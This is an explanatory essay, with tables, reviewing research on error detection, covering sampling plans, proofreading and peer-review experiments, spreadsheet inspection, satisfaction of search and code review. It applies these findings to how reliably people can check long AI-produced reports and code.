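If the number of errors grows in proportion to the document's length, about 60 checks are enough at any length. If there are five errors however long the document is, the reviewer has to check about 45% of it. Aslam and colleagues show that, to have probability c of finding at least one of f errors, checking a fraction 1 − (1 − c)^(1/f) of the document is always enough and is very nearly the minimum. For 95% confidence, that means checking 26% of the document if there are ten errors, 78% if there are two and 95% if there is one. To be certain that there are no errors,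 the reviewer has to check the whole document.

Checking a fixed percentage of every document doesn't give a fixed level of assurance. Aslam and colleagues criticize laws that require officials to recount 1% of precincts. They note that, by the rule of three, such a recount has a 95% chance of catching fraud only if the fraud affects at least 300 precincts.

When a sample contained too many defects, Dodge and Romig also had someone inspect the whole batch and replace every defective piece. With batches of 1,000, samples of 145 and one defect allowed per sample, the average after inspection never exceeds 0.5% defective, however bad the incoming work is, because worse batches fail more often and get a full inspection. A reviewer on a fixed budget can't add full inspections, but a team that reviews a stream of AI reports could if it had spare hours whenever the quality dropped.

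Such a team might also tolerate an error or two in the sample. For batches of 1,000, Dodge and Romig compare a sample of 75 with no defects allowed and a sample of 170 with up to two allowed. Both give the same protection against batches that are 3% defective. But if the work is normally 0.45% defective, 29% of batches fail the first test and need full inspection, compared with 4% for the second. Including those full inspections, the first plan averages 340 checks per batch and the second 205.

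### Missed errors and clustered errors

The discussion so far has assumed that the checker never makes a mistake. Veterinary researchers can't assume this, because they use imperfect tests to decide whether a herd or a shipment is free of disease. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade”*, considers a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected, and a swab test that detects 80% of infections. An inspector needs to swab 79 animals for a 95% chance of at least one positive result, compared with 63 if the test were perfect.

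If the checker recognizes a sampled error with probability s, the chance of finding any particular error is s × b/n. For the 40-claim document, a checker who recognizes 60% of errors, a common figure in published software inspections, would pass the flawed version 85% of the time instead of 76%. Even after checking all 40 claims, this checker would miss both errors 16% of the time. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that proving with certainty that a population is free of infection would take a perfect test of every individual.

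Clustering of errors can make a spot check much better or much worse, depending on how the reviewer picks the sample. Suppose a report has 40 sections of ten claims each, ten of the 400 claims are false, and the reviewer has time to check 40. If the false claims are scattered at random, the reviewer misses all of them 34% of the time, however they pick the 40 claims. If all ten are in one section, perhaps because the author misread a source, a reviewer who checks four whole sections picked at random misses them 90% of the time. Checking 40 individual claims picked at random misses them 34% of the time, and checking one claim from every section always finds one.

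Dodge and Romig similarly advised sampling each part of a batch in proportion to its size when quality varies from one part to another. This is difficult with documents because isolated claims are slow to check. Reading whole sections is the worst choice when errors cluster, but it is tempting because a reviewer who has worked through the background to one claim can check its neighbors quickly.

### Contradictions between distant parts

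Some errors are visible only when a reviewer compares different parts of a document. A report might count part-time workers as employed in one chapter and leave them out in another. Each figure matches its source, so a reviewer who checks only one will pass it. Code has the same problem when a defect depends on two distant files.

If a reviewer checks b of n claims at random and can notice a contradiction only when both claims are in the sample, the chance of catching it is b(b − 1)/(n(n − 1)), or roughly the square of the coverage (the share of claims checked). With five checks, the chance is 1.3% in a document of 40 claims and 0.3% in one of 80. Checking half of a long document finds only about a quarter of such contradictions, and finding 95% of them requires checking more than 97% of the claims. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows, from 780 among 40 claims to 3,160 among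 80. Most pairs are unrelated, so the number of real contradictions need not grow that fast. But random sampling is a poor way to find them, and searching the whole document for every use of a key term or figure would probably work better.

Bańka and Chudziak's tests couldn't show this effect because each document was a set of separate claims drawn from a dataset, with no argument connecting them. Their model also treats all false claims as equally important.

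### Choosing what to check

A reviewer who knows where errors are likely, or where they would do the most harm, can do better than a uniform random sample. Election auditors face a similar problem because a large precinct can hide more fraudulent votes than a small one. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest found that giving precincts with more possible error a higher chance of selection can cut the number of votes to recount by a factor of two or three, compared with uniform sampling. They assume a cheat knows the auditors' method but not which precincts they will draw. The selection therefore has to stay partly random, since a cheat could safely corrupt any precinct that the method never selects.

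Disagreement between automated checkers may be a good guide to risk in AI output. In the cardiology test, AI judges had disputed some of the claims that the verifier accepted. The experts found errors in 27.3% of the disputed claims they checked, against 2.2% of those picked at random. The first figure must be 3 out of 11, since the experts found only five errors in all, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Their sample also included more than its share of disputed claims, so although 5 of its 100 claims were wrong, the adjusted estimate for the whole set was 3.2%. Any error rate based on sampling by risk needs the same adjustment.

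Sampling by risk also leaves most low-risk claims unchecked, and these usually far outnumber the high-risk ones. If the 3.2% is a weighted average of the two rates, the judges had disputed only about 4% of the accepted claims, or about 540. Checking all of those would find roughly 150 errors, compared with 17 for a random sample of the same size. About 300 errors, two-thirds of the total, would remain among the claims no judge had disputed.

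## Experiments on proofreaders and peer reviewers

Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have planted errors in texts and counted how many readers find. The results are a good guide to how many errors careful readers miss, but they provide little evidence about the effect of text length, because hardly any of the studies varied it.

*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviewed 26 experiments from 12 journal articles, all comparing reading on a screen with reading on paper. The table lists six of the experiments in order of text length and gives only the results for paper. Several figures are approximate, because Vitello estimated some results from graphs and the lengths of the longest texts depend on how fast people read.

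| Experiment | Readers | Text | Planted errors | Time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hargis and colleagues, 2017 | 31, mean age 21 | 236 words | 16 in spelling and grammar | 3 minutes | 55% |
| Wharton-Michael, 2008 | 42 students, mostly in journalism | 550 words | 17 in grammar, spelling, punctuation and formatting | 8 minutes | 57% |
| Wright and Lickorish, 1983 | 16, mean age 45 | 1,500 words | 25 typing mistakes, 14 other changes to the text | Own pace, about 10 minutes | 82% |
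| Ziefle, 1998 | 20 students | 1,800 words | One misspelling per 120 words | About 9 minutes | 78% |
| Wilkinson and Robinshaw, 1987 | 24, mean age 46 | About 9,000 words | Two per 16 lines, in spacing, spelling and capitals | 50 minutes | 76% |
| Gould and Grischkowsky, 1984 | 24 clerk-typists | About 9,000 words per session | One misspelling per 150 words | 45 minutes, six times | 70% |

The detection rate didn't fall as the texts got longer. If anything, readers did worst on the shortest ones. Readers given 236 words had time to read them twice and still missed nearly half of the errors, while the clerk-typists missed 30% in texts about 40 times as long.

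This is weak evidence that length is harmless, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Grammar mistakes may be harder to spot than misspellings, and clerk-typists probably had more practice than students. Black and Watts planted 12 typing errors in each of several magazine texts of about 350 words, and their readers found about 80% of them (48 out of every 60), far above the rates for the other two short texts. More importantly, people with longer texts also had more time, from 3 minutes up to 45, so these experiments can't show the effect of length when review time is fixed.

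Vitello also lists what the experimenters varied, such as fonts, screen resolution and the topic of the text, but the list doesn't include document length or reading pace. The closest variable is page length. In two experiments from 1987, Gould and colleagues at IBM split articles of about 1,000 words into pages of 22 or 28 lines. On paper, 16 people found 77% of the errors with short pages and 79% with long ones, and another 12 people found 83% and 79%. Page length apparently made little difference, but the articles were equally long, so the experiments didn't test the effect of document length.

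### Proofreading for hours

A reviewer with ten times as much to read might get more time for it, but fatigue then becomes a concern. One form of fatigue is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which people on a monotonous watch detect fewer signals as time goes on. The usual example is a radar operator who misses more blips late in a shift. The operator may have stopped noticing them or become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Proofreading is also dull, and the errors are often far apart. But a misspelling stays on the page, so a proofreader whose mind has wandered can reread the line, while a radar operator can't go back to a missed blip.

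Gould and Grischkowsky had their clerk-typists proofread for 45 minutes in each of six one-hour work periods. The typists missed about 30% of the misspellings in every period on paper, and between 30% and 35% on screen, with no steady trend. They also sped up on paper, from about 0.8 pages a minute in the first two hours to about one page a minute afterwards, without missing more misspellings. They may have rested during the remaining 15 minutes of each hour.

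Wilkinson and Robinshaw found a decline within 50 minutes, but only on screen.

| Minutes into the session | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed on paper | 22% | 25% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Errors missed on screen | 25% | 33% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Lines read on paper | 145 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Lines read on screen | 110 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 125 |

The screen readers missed more errors at the end, but they were also reading faster. The random-search formula can roughly separate the effect of speed from that of less effective searching. If they had searched as effectively at the end as at the start, reading 125 lines instead of 110 would have raised their misses from 25% to about 30%. To explain the remaining eight percentage points, k, the amount of effective searching per unit of time, would have to fall by about a fifth. That looks like a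 vigilance decrement, though the inputs are approximate values read from a graph.

The screen, a 12-inch monitor with light green text on a darker green background, may have been the cause. In 2016, Köpper, Mayr and Buchner used modern laptops and had one group proofread 7 short stories and another group 21. Each story took three minutes, so the groups proofread for 21 and 63 minutes. The average score per story, errors found minus false alarms, was about 12 in both groups. The average could hide a late decline if practice helped people early on, and the two groups were in separate experiments. Still, an hour of proofreading doesn't seem to tire people very much.

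For teams that respond to longer work by scheduling longer reviews, these results are fairly reassuring, at least for spelling.

### Less time per page

People usually make more mistakes when they do a task faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. To measure it in proofreading, an experimenter would have to set different paces for the same text, because comparing people who happened to read at different speeds can be misleading. In another of the 1987 IBM experiments, nine people read printed pages at 222 words a minute and found 85% of the errors. On screen, they slowed to 165 words a minute and found only 69%. The poor display presumably caused both changes by making the text harder to read and the errors harder to see.

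Difficult material can do the same, so a reviewer's slow pace may be a sign of trouble rather than care.

The experiments by Köpper and colleagues are more informative about a shortage of time, because their readers couldn't finish in the time allowed. The stories in the first experiment averaged 870 words and contained 30 errors, and readers got through only about 500 words in three minutes. If the errors were evenly spread, that part contained about 17, so a reader who found 12 caught roughly 70% of the errors in what they read but only 40% of those in the whole story. A later experiment, in which readers had two minutes for 539-word stories containing 20 errors, produced almost the same percentages.

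These readers seem to have dealt with the time limit mainly by leaving text unread. At the same pace, someone with ten minutes would read about 1,670 words. They would find 70% of the misspellings and grammar mistakes in a report of that length, but 7% in a report ten times as long, even though they read just as carefully.

They could instead skim the whole longer report. By the random-search formula, a reader who finds 70% of errors at the normal pace would then find about 11%. Even that may well be too high, since it would require reading 1,670 words a minute, far faster than any pace in these experiments. Either way, the detection rate falls sharply because the reader has less time per word of the report, not because they get tired.

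### Errors of meaning and familiar text

Almost all the experiments in Vitello's review used spelling errors, either alone or with other surface mistakes. Spelling errors probably matter least in AI-written text, since language models rarely misspell words. The experiments also used human-written texts, such as newspaper articles and short stories.

A few researchers planted errors that readers couldn't spot from the shape of a word. Creed, Dennis and Newstead gave 30 undergraduates a text with 18 errors, either on paper or as three screenfuls, and told them to read it once. On paper, the students found an average of 5.1 wrong letters that looked different from the right ones, 4.8 that looked similar, and 4.4 syntax errors. If there were six errors of each type, the students found 85%, 80% and 73% of them.

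In 2015, Shibata, Takano and Tano planted five errors of meaning in a newspaper article. Their 24 readers had four minutes and found about 60% of the errors on paper and 50% on a tablet. Both rates are lower than most of the rates for misspellings, even though the article was only a page long. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few errors and the texts were so different.

Readers in that experiment pointed at the text and slid a finger or pen along it more often on paper, and those who did so tended to find more errors. The researchers suggested that without pointing, people may find it harder to compare distant parts of a text. Vitello cautions that the experiment didn't manipulate pointing and that some readers had trouble with the tablet. But catching contradictions in a long report depends on comparing distant parts. Experiments with misspellings can't test this ability,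 so they could miss one of the main ways length makes checking harder.

Length also limits how well the reader can get to know the text. In a 1983 experiment by Levy, people with limited time detected more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. *Proofreading familiar text*, a follow-up with three experiments, removed a possible flaw in that work and found that familiarity made people faster and more accurate. The third experiment indicated that they processed familiar text more efficiently, rather than skipping analysis of its appearance or meaning.

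In a fixed amount of time, a reviewer can read a short report twice but a long one only once, if at all. The second reading and the familiarity it brings should help the reviewer find errors in the short report. In the random-search model, this would be another reason for k to fall as the work gets longer. This is an inference, because the familiarity experiments didn't compare short texts with long ones.

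Having written a text may affect proofreading differently from other kinds of familiarity with it. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, used a realistic writing and proofreading task to investigate the common intuition that people find it harder to proofread their own work. If the intuition is right, a person checking an AI system's report has an advantage over someone checking their own report, but also starts out knowing much less about what the report says.

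### Peer reviewers given flawed papers

Checking an AI-written report is more like checking whether a scientific paper's conclusions follow from its methods than like looking for typos. Medical editors have tested peer reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate flaws. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight.

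Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number. Some reviewers didn't know they were in a study. The researchers pooled them with a similar group who did know, and the combined average of 1.9 was in line with the rest.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), a larger trial at the same journal, tested whether training helps. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about ways of organizing clinical work. All 609 reviewers who agreed to take part received the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

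On the second paper, reviewers with the self-teaching package found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, estimates that trained reviewers find 0.55 more errors, based on one trial with 418 reviewers, and rates the certainty of that estimate as low.

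*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers across all three groups found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, a detection rate of 29% to 33%. The small rise may have little to do with learning, because weaker reviewers dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, while those who continued had found 2.67. Individual results also varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so it was common for a reviewer to find only one error or as many as four.

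Schroter and colleagues give several reasons why the detection rates might be misleading. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them either more or less careful. Some searched harder after working out that the papers had been tampered with. Others may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection, in which case the rates understate how many they could have found.

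Haste probably doesn't explain most of the misses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers in this trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109. At an ordinary proofreading pace of 200 words a minute, either is enough time to read more than 20,000 words, several times the length of a typical medical paper. All three groups also spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, but didn't find fewer errors in it.

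If the random-search formula applied, a reviewer who finds 29% of the major errors in 110 minutes would need nearly nine hours to find 80%. Even that is probably optimistic, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a method of assigning patients is biased won't discover the problem by rereading the page. The detection rate for such errors can be low even in short work, so it has less room to fall as the work gets longer.

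Specific questions may help more than general training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a report of a clinical trial each used an online tool to check one manuscript for nine kinds of reporting problem. They classified an average of 6.39 items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. These scores also count items correctly judged to be fine, so they aren't detection rates. Reminders alone don't seem to be enough, since Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check a checklist's items had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work.

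None of these trials compared long manuscripts with short ones. The *BMJ* papers had the same number of planted errors, and their authors and topics differed, so differences between the three averages don't show the effect of length.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are a useful intermediate case because an error can be a slip in one formula or a mistake about how the whole model should work. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and took steps to prevent them from rushing. They first worked alone, then inspected it again in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and groups found 83%.

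*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people working alone found 56% of the errors. Certified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. Panko also cites an experiment on program code by Johnson and Tjahjono, in which individuals found 23% of the planted errors, teams of three found 44% on average, and even the best team found only 63%.

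Adding reviewers is one way to put more effort into checking longer work, but it helps less than it would if reviewers found errors independently. Three students who each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error would together find 95% of errors, but the groups found 83%. In the code experiment, independence would predict 54%, but the observed rate was 44%. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, although Panko notes that the groups' gains came from the errors that individuals found hardest.

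These experiments didn't compare spreadsheets of different sizes either. Panko estimates that developers leave uncorrected errors in 2% to 5% of formulas, or 20 to 50 errors in a spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas. An inspector who found 63% of them would leave 7 to 19, and a team that found 83% would leave 3 to 9. These figures hold only if inspectors examine a large spreadsheet as carefully as the students examined a small one. Panko recommends dividing the work into small modules and inspecting every formula, which keeps the inspection careful but takes more time as the spreadsheet grows.

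Checking only the risky formulas saves time, but Panko expects it to miss most errors, because there are probably tens of ordinary formulas for every complex one. The other quick option is to look over the spreadsheet and see whether the results seem reasonable. Panko considers this a good way to begin, but found no evidence that it substantially reduces error rates or catches the most serious errors.

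## Missed targets after a first find: satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that people who spotted one abnormality on an X-ray became more likely to miss another. They called this satisfaction of search because they thought the first find satisfied readers, who then stopped looking. If people who review documents and code do the same, they could miss a larger share of the errors in longer work simply because it contains more of them, even when they have plenty of time.

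*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews half a century of research on the effect. Researchers have found it when people read X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and when undergraduates look for Ts on a screen full of Ls. By one estimate cited in the review, the effect accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of radiology error.

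### The same lesion with and without a nodule

An image with two abnormalities may be harder to read for reasons other than satisfaction of search, so comparing it with an image that has only one doesn't prove much. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, avoided this problem by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot, to images that already contained a real lesion. The nodule never overlapped the lesion, which looked the same with and without it. The researchers analyzed only readers' reports about the real lesion.

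Readers can catch more lesions just by reporting every doubtful spot, so the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of lesions caught against the rate of false alarms as the reader's standard for reporting loosens. The area under it measures how well the reader can tell lesions from normal tissue, regardless of how readily they report them. On average, this area was significantly smaller when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers into one curve (p = 0.080).

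According to Adamo and colleagues, early experiments with film X-rays mostly showed readers catching fewer lesions with no change in false alarms. Later experiments with computed radiographs were more likely to show a drop in both, which suggests that readers had become more reluctant to report anything. Nobody knows why this changed, though viewing time doesn't seem to explain it. A reviewer who has already left ten comments might also hold back a doubtful eleventh. An error goes unreported whether the reviewer misses it or withholds it, but asking the reviewer for a list of doubts might recover one that was withheld.

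### A bias in the arithmetic

Psychologists have usually compared how often people find a faint target on its own with how often they find it after finding a conspicuous one. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this comparison can suggest an effect even when finding the first target doesn't make people more likely to miss the second. The comparison leaves out images in which people found the faint target first, which tend to be those where it was easy to find.

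In their example, people find target A 65% of the time and target B 90% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect finding the other, so they find both in 58.5% of images. If they find B first in four-fifths of those, they find B and then A in 46.8% of images, and only B in 31.5%. The usual calculation divides 46.8 by the sum of 46.8 and 31.5, which gives about 60%. That looks like a drop of five percentage points from 65%, even though finding B had no effect on finding A.

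When Becker and colleagues corrected for this in two experiments of their own, the effect disappeared. In a third data set, from another laboratory, it shrank by about half but remained clearly significant. The 1990 radiology result doesn't have this problem, because Berbaum's group counted every case. But in one of the group's later studies, the effect became significant only after the researchers dropped the 15% of cases in which readers had not reported the added lesion. Satisfaction of search is probably real but smaller than much of the literature suggests.

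### Stopping early

In 1991, Berbaum's group found that radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities on chest X-rays when a second one was present. The time they spent did not differ significantly between X-rays with one abnormality and those with two, although readers who stop after the first find should spend less time on the image. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, accordingly describes the idea that readers stop searching early as incorrect.

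Newer evidence partly supports the idea that readers search less after a first find. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that total time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first find, which can conceal a shorter search. In a 2013 study of chest CT scans, for example, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule but 12 seconds less on all the others.

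For their own experiment, they hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 young adults to find them, allowing an average of 30 seconds per picture. A picture could contain an easy face, a faint one, both or neither. The faint face was identical whether or not the easy one was there. They also gave 18 radiologists a shorter version of the test.

| | 60 young adults | 18 radiologists |
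|---|---|---|
| Faint face found when alone | 58% | 69% |
| Faint face found when an easy face was also present | 48% | 50% |
| Search time before giving up, faint face alone and missed | 16.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| Search time before giving up, easy face found and faint one missed | 12.8 seconds | About 17.4 seconds |

The last figure for radiologists is an estimate, because a programming error lost their reporting times. The drop in detection remained significant in both groups after Becker's correction. The young adults who searched longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces.

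The random-search formula suggests that shorter searches could explain nearly the whole drop. If 16.5 seconds of searching finds 58% of the faint faces, 12.8 seconds should find 49%, which is close to the 48% that the young adults found. The formula predicts 47% for the radiologists, who found 50%. This check is rough because the search times come only from pictures in which people missed the faint face.

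People may stop early because they don't expect to find anything else. Only 12 of the 60 pictures that each young adult saw contained two faces. An earlier study with the same kind of task, *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2023), varied how common two-face pictures were. People missed more second faces when they were rare.

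### Similar targets and a full memory

People also miss second targets while they are still searching, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation. One reason is that a first find seems to bias them toward similar targets. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage-screening task with nearly 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second items when the two had the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and did best when the items were identical. Even then, they missed the second item more often than they would have if it had been the only target, so this bias doesn't explain all the misses either.

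Another possibility is that the first find takes up working memory. In one experiment, people were better at finding the second target if the first vanished from the screen once found. In another, the search ended after the first find, and the same display came back a little later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone. This is encouraging for code review, where the author usually fixes the reported bugs and the reviewer can look again, though a second look takes more time.

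People also often miss a second target if their eyes land on it within about half a second of the first. This probably matters less for review, because reviewers usually spend far longer than that thinking about an error before they move on.

Adamo and colleagues propose a single mechanism for all of this, in which the first target found becomes the mental template for the rest of the search. The template occupies memory, draws attention to similar items and fades with time. The theory predicts that misses should fall gradually as the second target gets more similar to the first, but researchers have yet to test this properly.

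### Looking without seeing

Eye tracking can help show where a search went wrong. Researchers distinguish between targets that people never look at, look at too briefly to recognize, and look at long enough to recognize but then dismiss. In 2013, Cain, Adamo and Mitroff used eye movements to sort missed second targets. Adamo and colleagues report that people never looked at about half of these targets and looked at the other half without detecting them. People rarely quit searching immediately after the first find.

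Unlike people searching for a T among Ls, radiologists in one study of chest X-rays had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Radiologists know where disease tends to appear, but a lesion can be hard to tell from healthy tissue, whereas a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it.

Code and prose are probably more like X-rays in this respect. A false sentence looks much like a true one, so a reviewer can read it without noticing the error, and an AI reviewer can open the right file and still miss the bug. If so, coverage is a poor guide to the detection rate.

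Failures to recognize a target are harder to separate from decisions to dismiss it. Researchers usually do this by setting a cutoff for how long the eyes rest on the target, but some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. In one study, radiologists instead described aloud what they were doing, and fewer of their misses turned out to be decisions to dismiss the target. Satisfaction of search also weakened, perhaps because talking made the radiologists more deliberate.

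### When errors are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the best-known result, from a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

This matters for long, mostly correct AI-produced work because a reviewer may read many pages in a row without finding an error. But fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. At Wolfe's rates, people looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 of the 500 targets in the first case and 3 of the 10 in the second.

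People in experiments may miss rare targets partly because they press buttons too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last response. They had become used to answering "no" and did so too fast. Reviewers don't give a rapid yes or no for every line, so they should make this kind of slip less often. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare, so speed of response is unlikely to be the only cause.

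Boredom may also cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the effect of rarity. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers couldn't assign people to let their minds wander. Still, reviewers' minds seem likely to wander in the same way during long stretches of correct text.

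Some kinds of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who is good at catching common bugs may still miss rare ones.

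These results give us reason to distrust the detection rates from proofreading experiments. The texts in those experiments had an error roughly every 30 to 150 words, probably far more than a good AI-written report has. Readers caught about 70% of the errors at both ends of that range, so rarity may not matter much within it, but nobody had to find one error in 50 pages.

The effect of rarity is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. A team could try something similar by planting errors in AI output and then telling reviewers which ones they missed.

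### An experiment in code review

Results from images may not carry over to text and code. Someone looking at an X-ray has to decide when they have looked enough, but a reader who stops before the end of a document knows that some of it is unread.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports the closest test in code review. In it, 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed one of two small Java changes. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The table shows how many developers found each of the other two bugs.

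| | Comment shown | No comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The only significant difference is in the top row. The comment on the first change was about code that crashes if it receives an empty value. Reviewers don't normally look for this, because they assume that whoever calls the code has already checked. The comment apparently reminded them to look, much as finding one kind of target helps people find more of the same. The comment on the second change was about a kind of logic error that reviewers look for anyway, and it made no significant difference.

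Satisfaction of search would show up in the rows for the other type of bug. In both changes, developers who saw a comment found that bug less often, but neither difference was significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are useful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. They also argue that a larger study would find only a trivial effect.

The results are too imprecise to support that last claim. Across both changes, 63% of the developers who saw a comment found the other type of bug, compared with 71% of those who saw none. That gap of about nine percentage points is close to the ten-point drop among the young adults who searched for faces, but with so few developers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 28-point drop to an 11-point gain.

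Reading someone else's comment is also different from finding a bug yourself. The researchers checked whether developers who found one bug were less likely to find a second and saw no significant effect. But skilled reviewers tend to find both bugs and weak reviewers tend to miss both, which could hide a moderate satisfaction-of-search effect. Some developers who missed the second logic bug said they had focused more on the first.

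### What this predicts about length

Satisfaction of search requires at least two errors, so it can occur in a 20-line change with two bugs but not in a 2,000-line change with one. Length matters only if longer work contains more errors, as it will if error density stays the same.

Even then, the effect on the detection rate may be small. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each error until they find one and a 50% chance after that, which is roughly the drop the young adults showed. The average detection rate then depends on the number of errors as follows.

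| Errors present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 57% | 54% | 52% | 50% |

Most of the fall in the detection rate happens within the first few errors. At 50 errors per 1,000 lines, a 200-line change has 10 errors and a 2,000-line change has 100, so satisfaction of search would make the detection rate only about two percentage points lower for the longer change. In the random-search model, the rate falls from 78% to 14% when the reviewer has one hour for each change.

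The share of errors found would fall more steeply if each new find made the next error harder to catch. Experiments that compare one target with two can't show whether this happens. The fall would be steepest for reviewers who stop once they have found enough errors to reject the work, as some of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers may have done. A reviewer who always stops at the first error finds at most 10% of the errors in the shorter change and 1% of those in the longer one.

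A first find could also encourage further searching. A reader who finds a mistake on page 3 of a 60-page report has good reason to expect more, and people who expect another target tend to keep looking. In AI-produced work with very few errors, the rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem than satisfaction of search. Rarity should lower the detection rate in longer work only if that work also has fewer errors per page.

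## Experiments on how people read large code changes

Large code changes could be harder to check than their length alone suggests, because some bugs span several files and reviewers have to keep more in mind to find them. Researchers have tested this with small and large changes, with bugs in the first and last files, and with bugs that span distant pieces of code. They have also tested structured reading methods that should help.

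### The same reviewers on small and large changes

Hardly any of the proofreading experiments varied length, but Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli did in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Their 50 participants, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed three changes to a text editor they had never worked on. They reviewed a small change first, then two larger ones in random order, with no time limit. Most of the errors were planted, and all of them would make the program behave incorrectly.

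| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Errors present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Review rate (lines per hour) | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |

The errors in the three changes weren't equally hard to find, so the researchers also compared a single type of bug, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. Change A had two bugs of this type, which reviewers caught 38% and 32% of the time. These differences are too large to be chance.

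The shortage of time per line is enough to explain the whole drop in detection, so these results don't show that people search large changes less effectively. Reviewers spent only about three times as long on changes that were 8 to 16 times the length of the small one. If someone finds 59% of the errors in 31 lines in 8.5 minutes, the random-search formula predicts that they would find 31% in change B and 15% in change A in the time reviewers took. The actual rate was 35% for both. This comparison is rough, because participants were still getting used to the code during the small review, and much of change A was moved code that needs little reading. But Baum and colleagues also say they can't tell whether reviewers were overloaded, read too fast or lost motivation.

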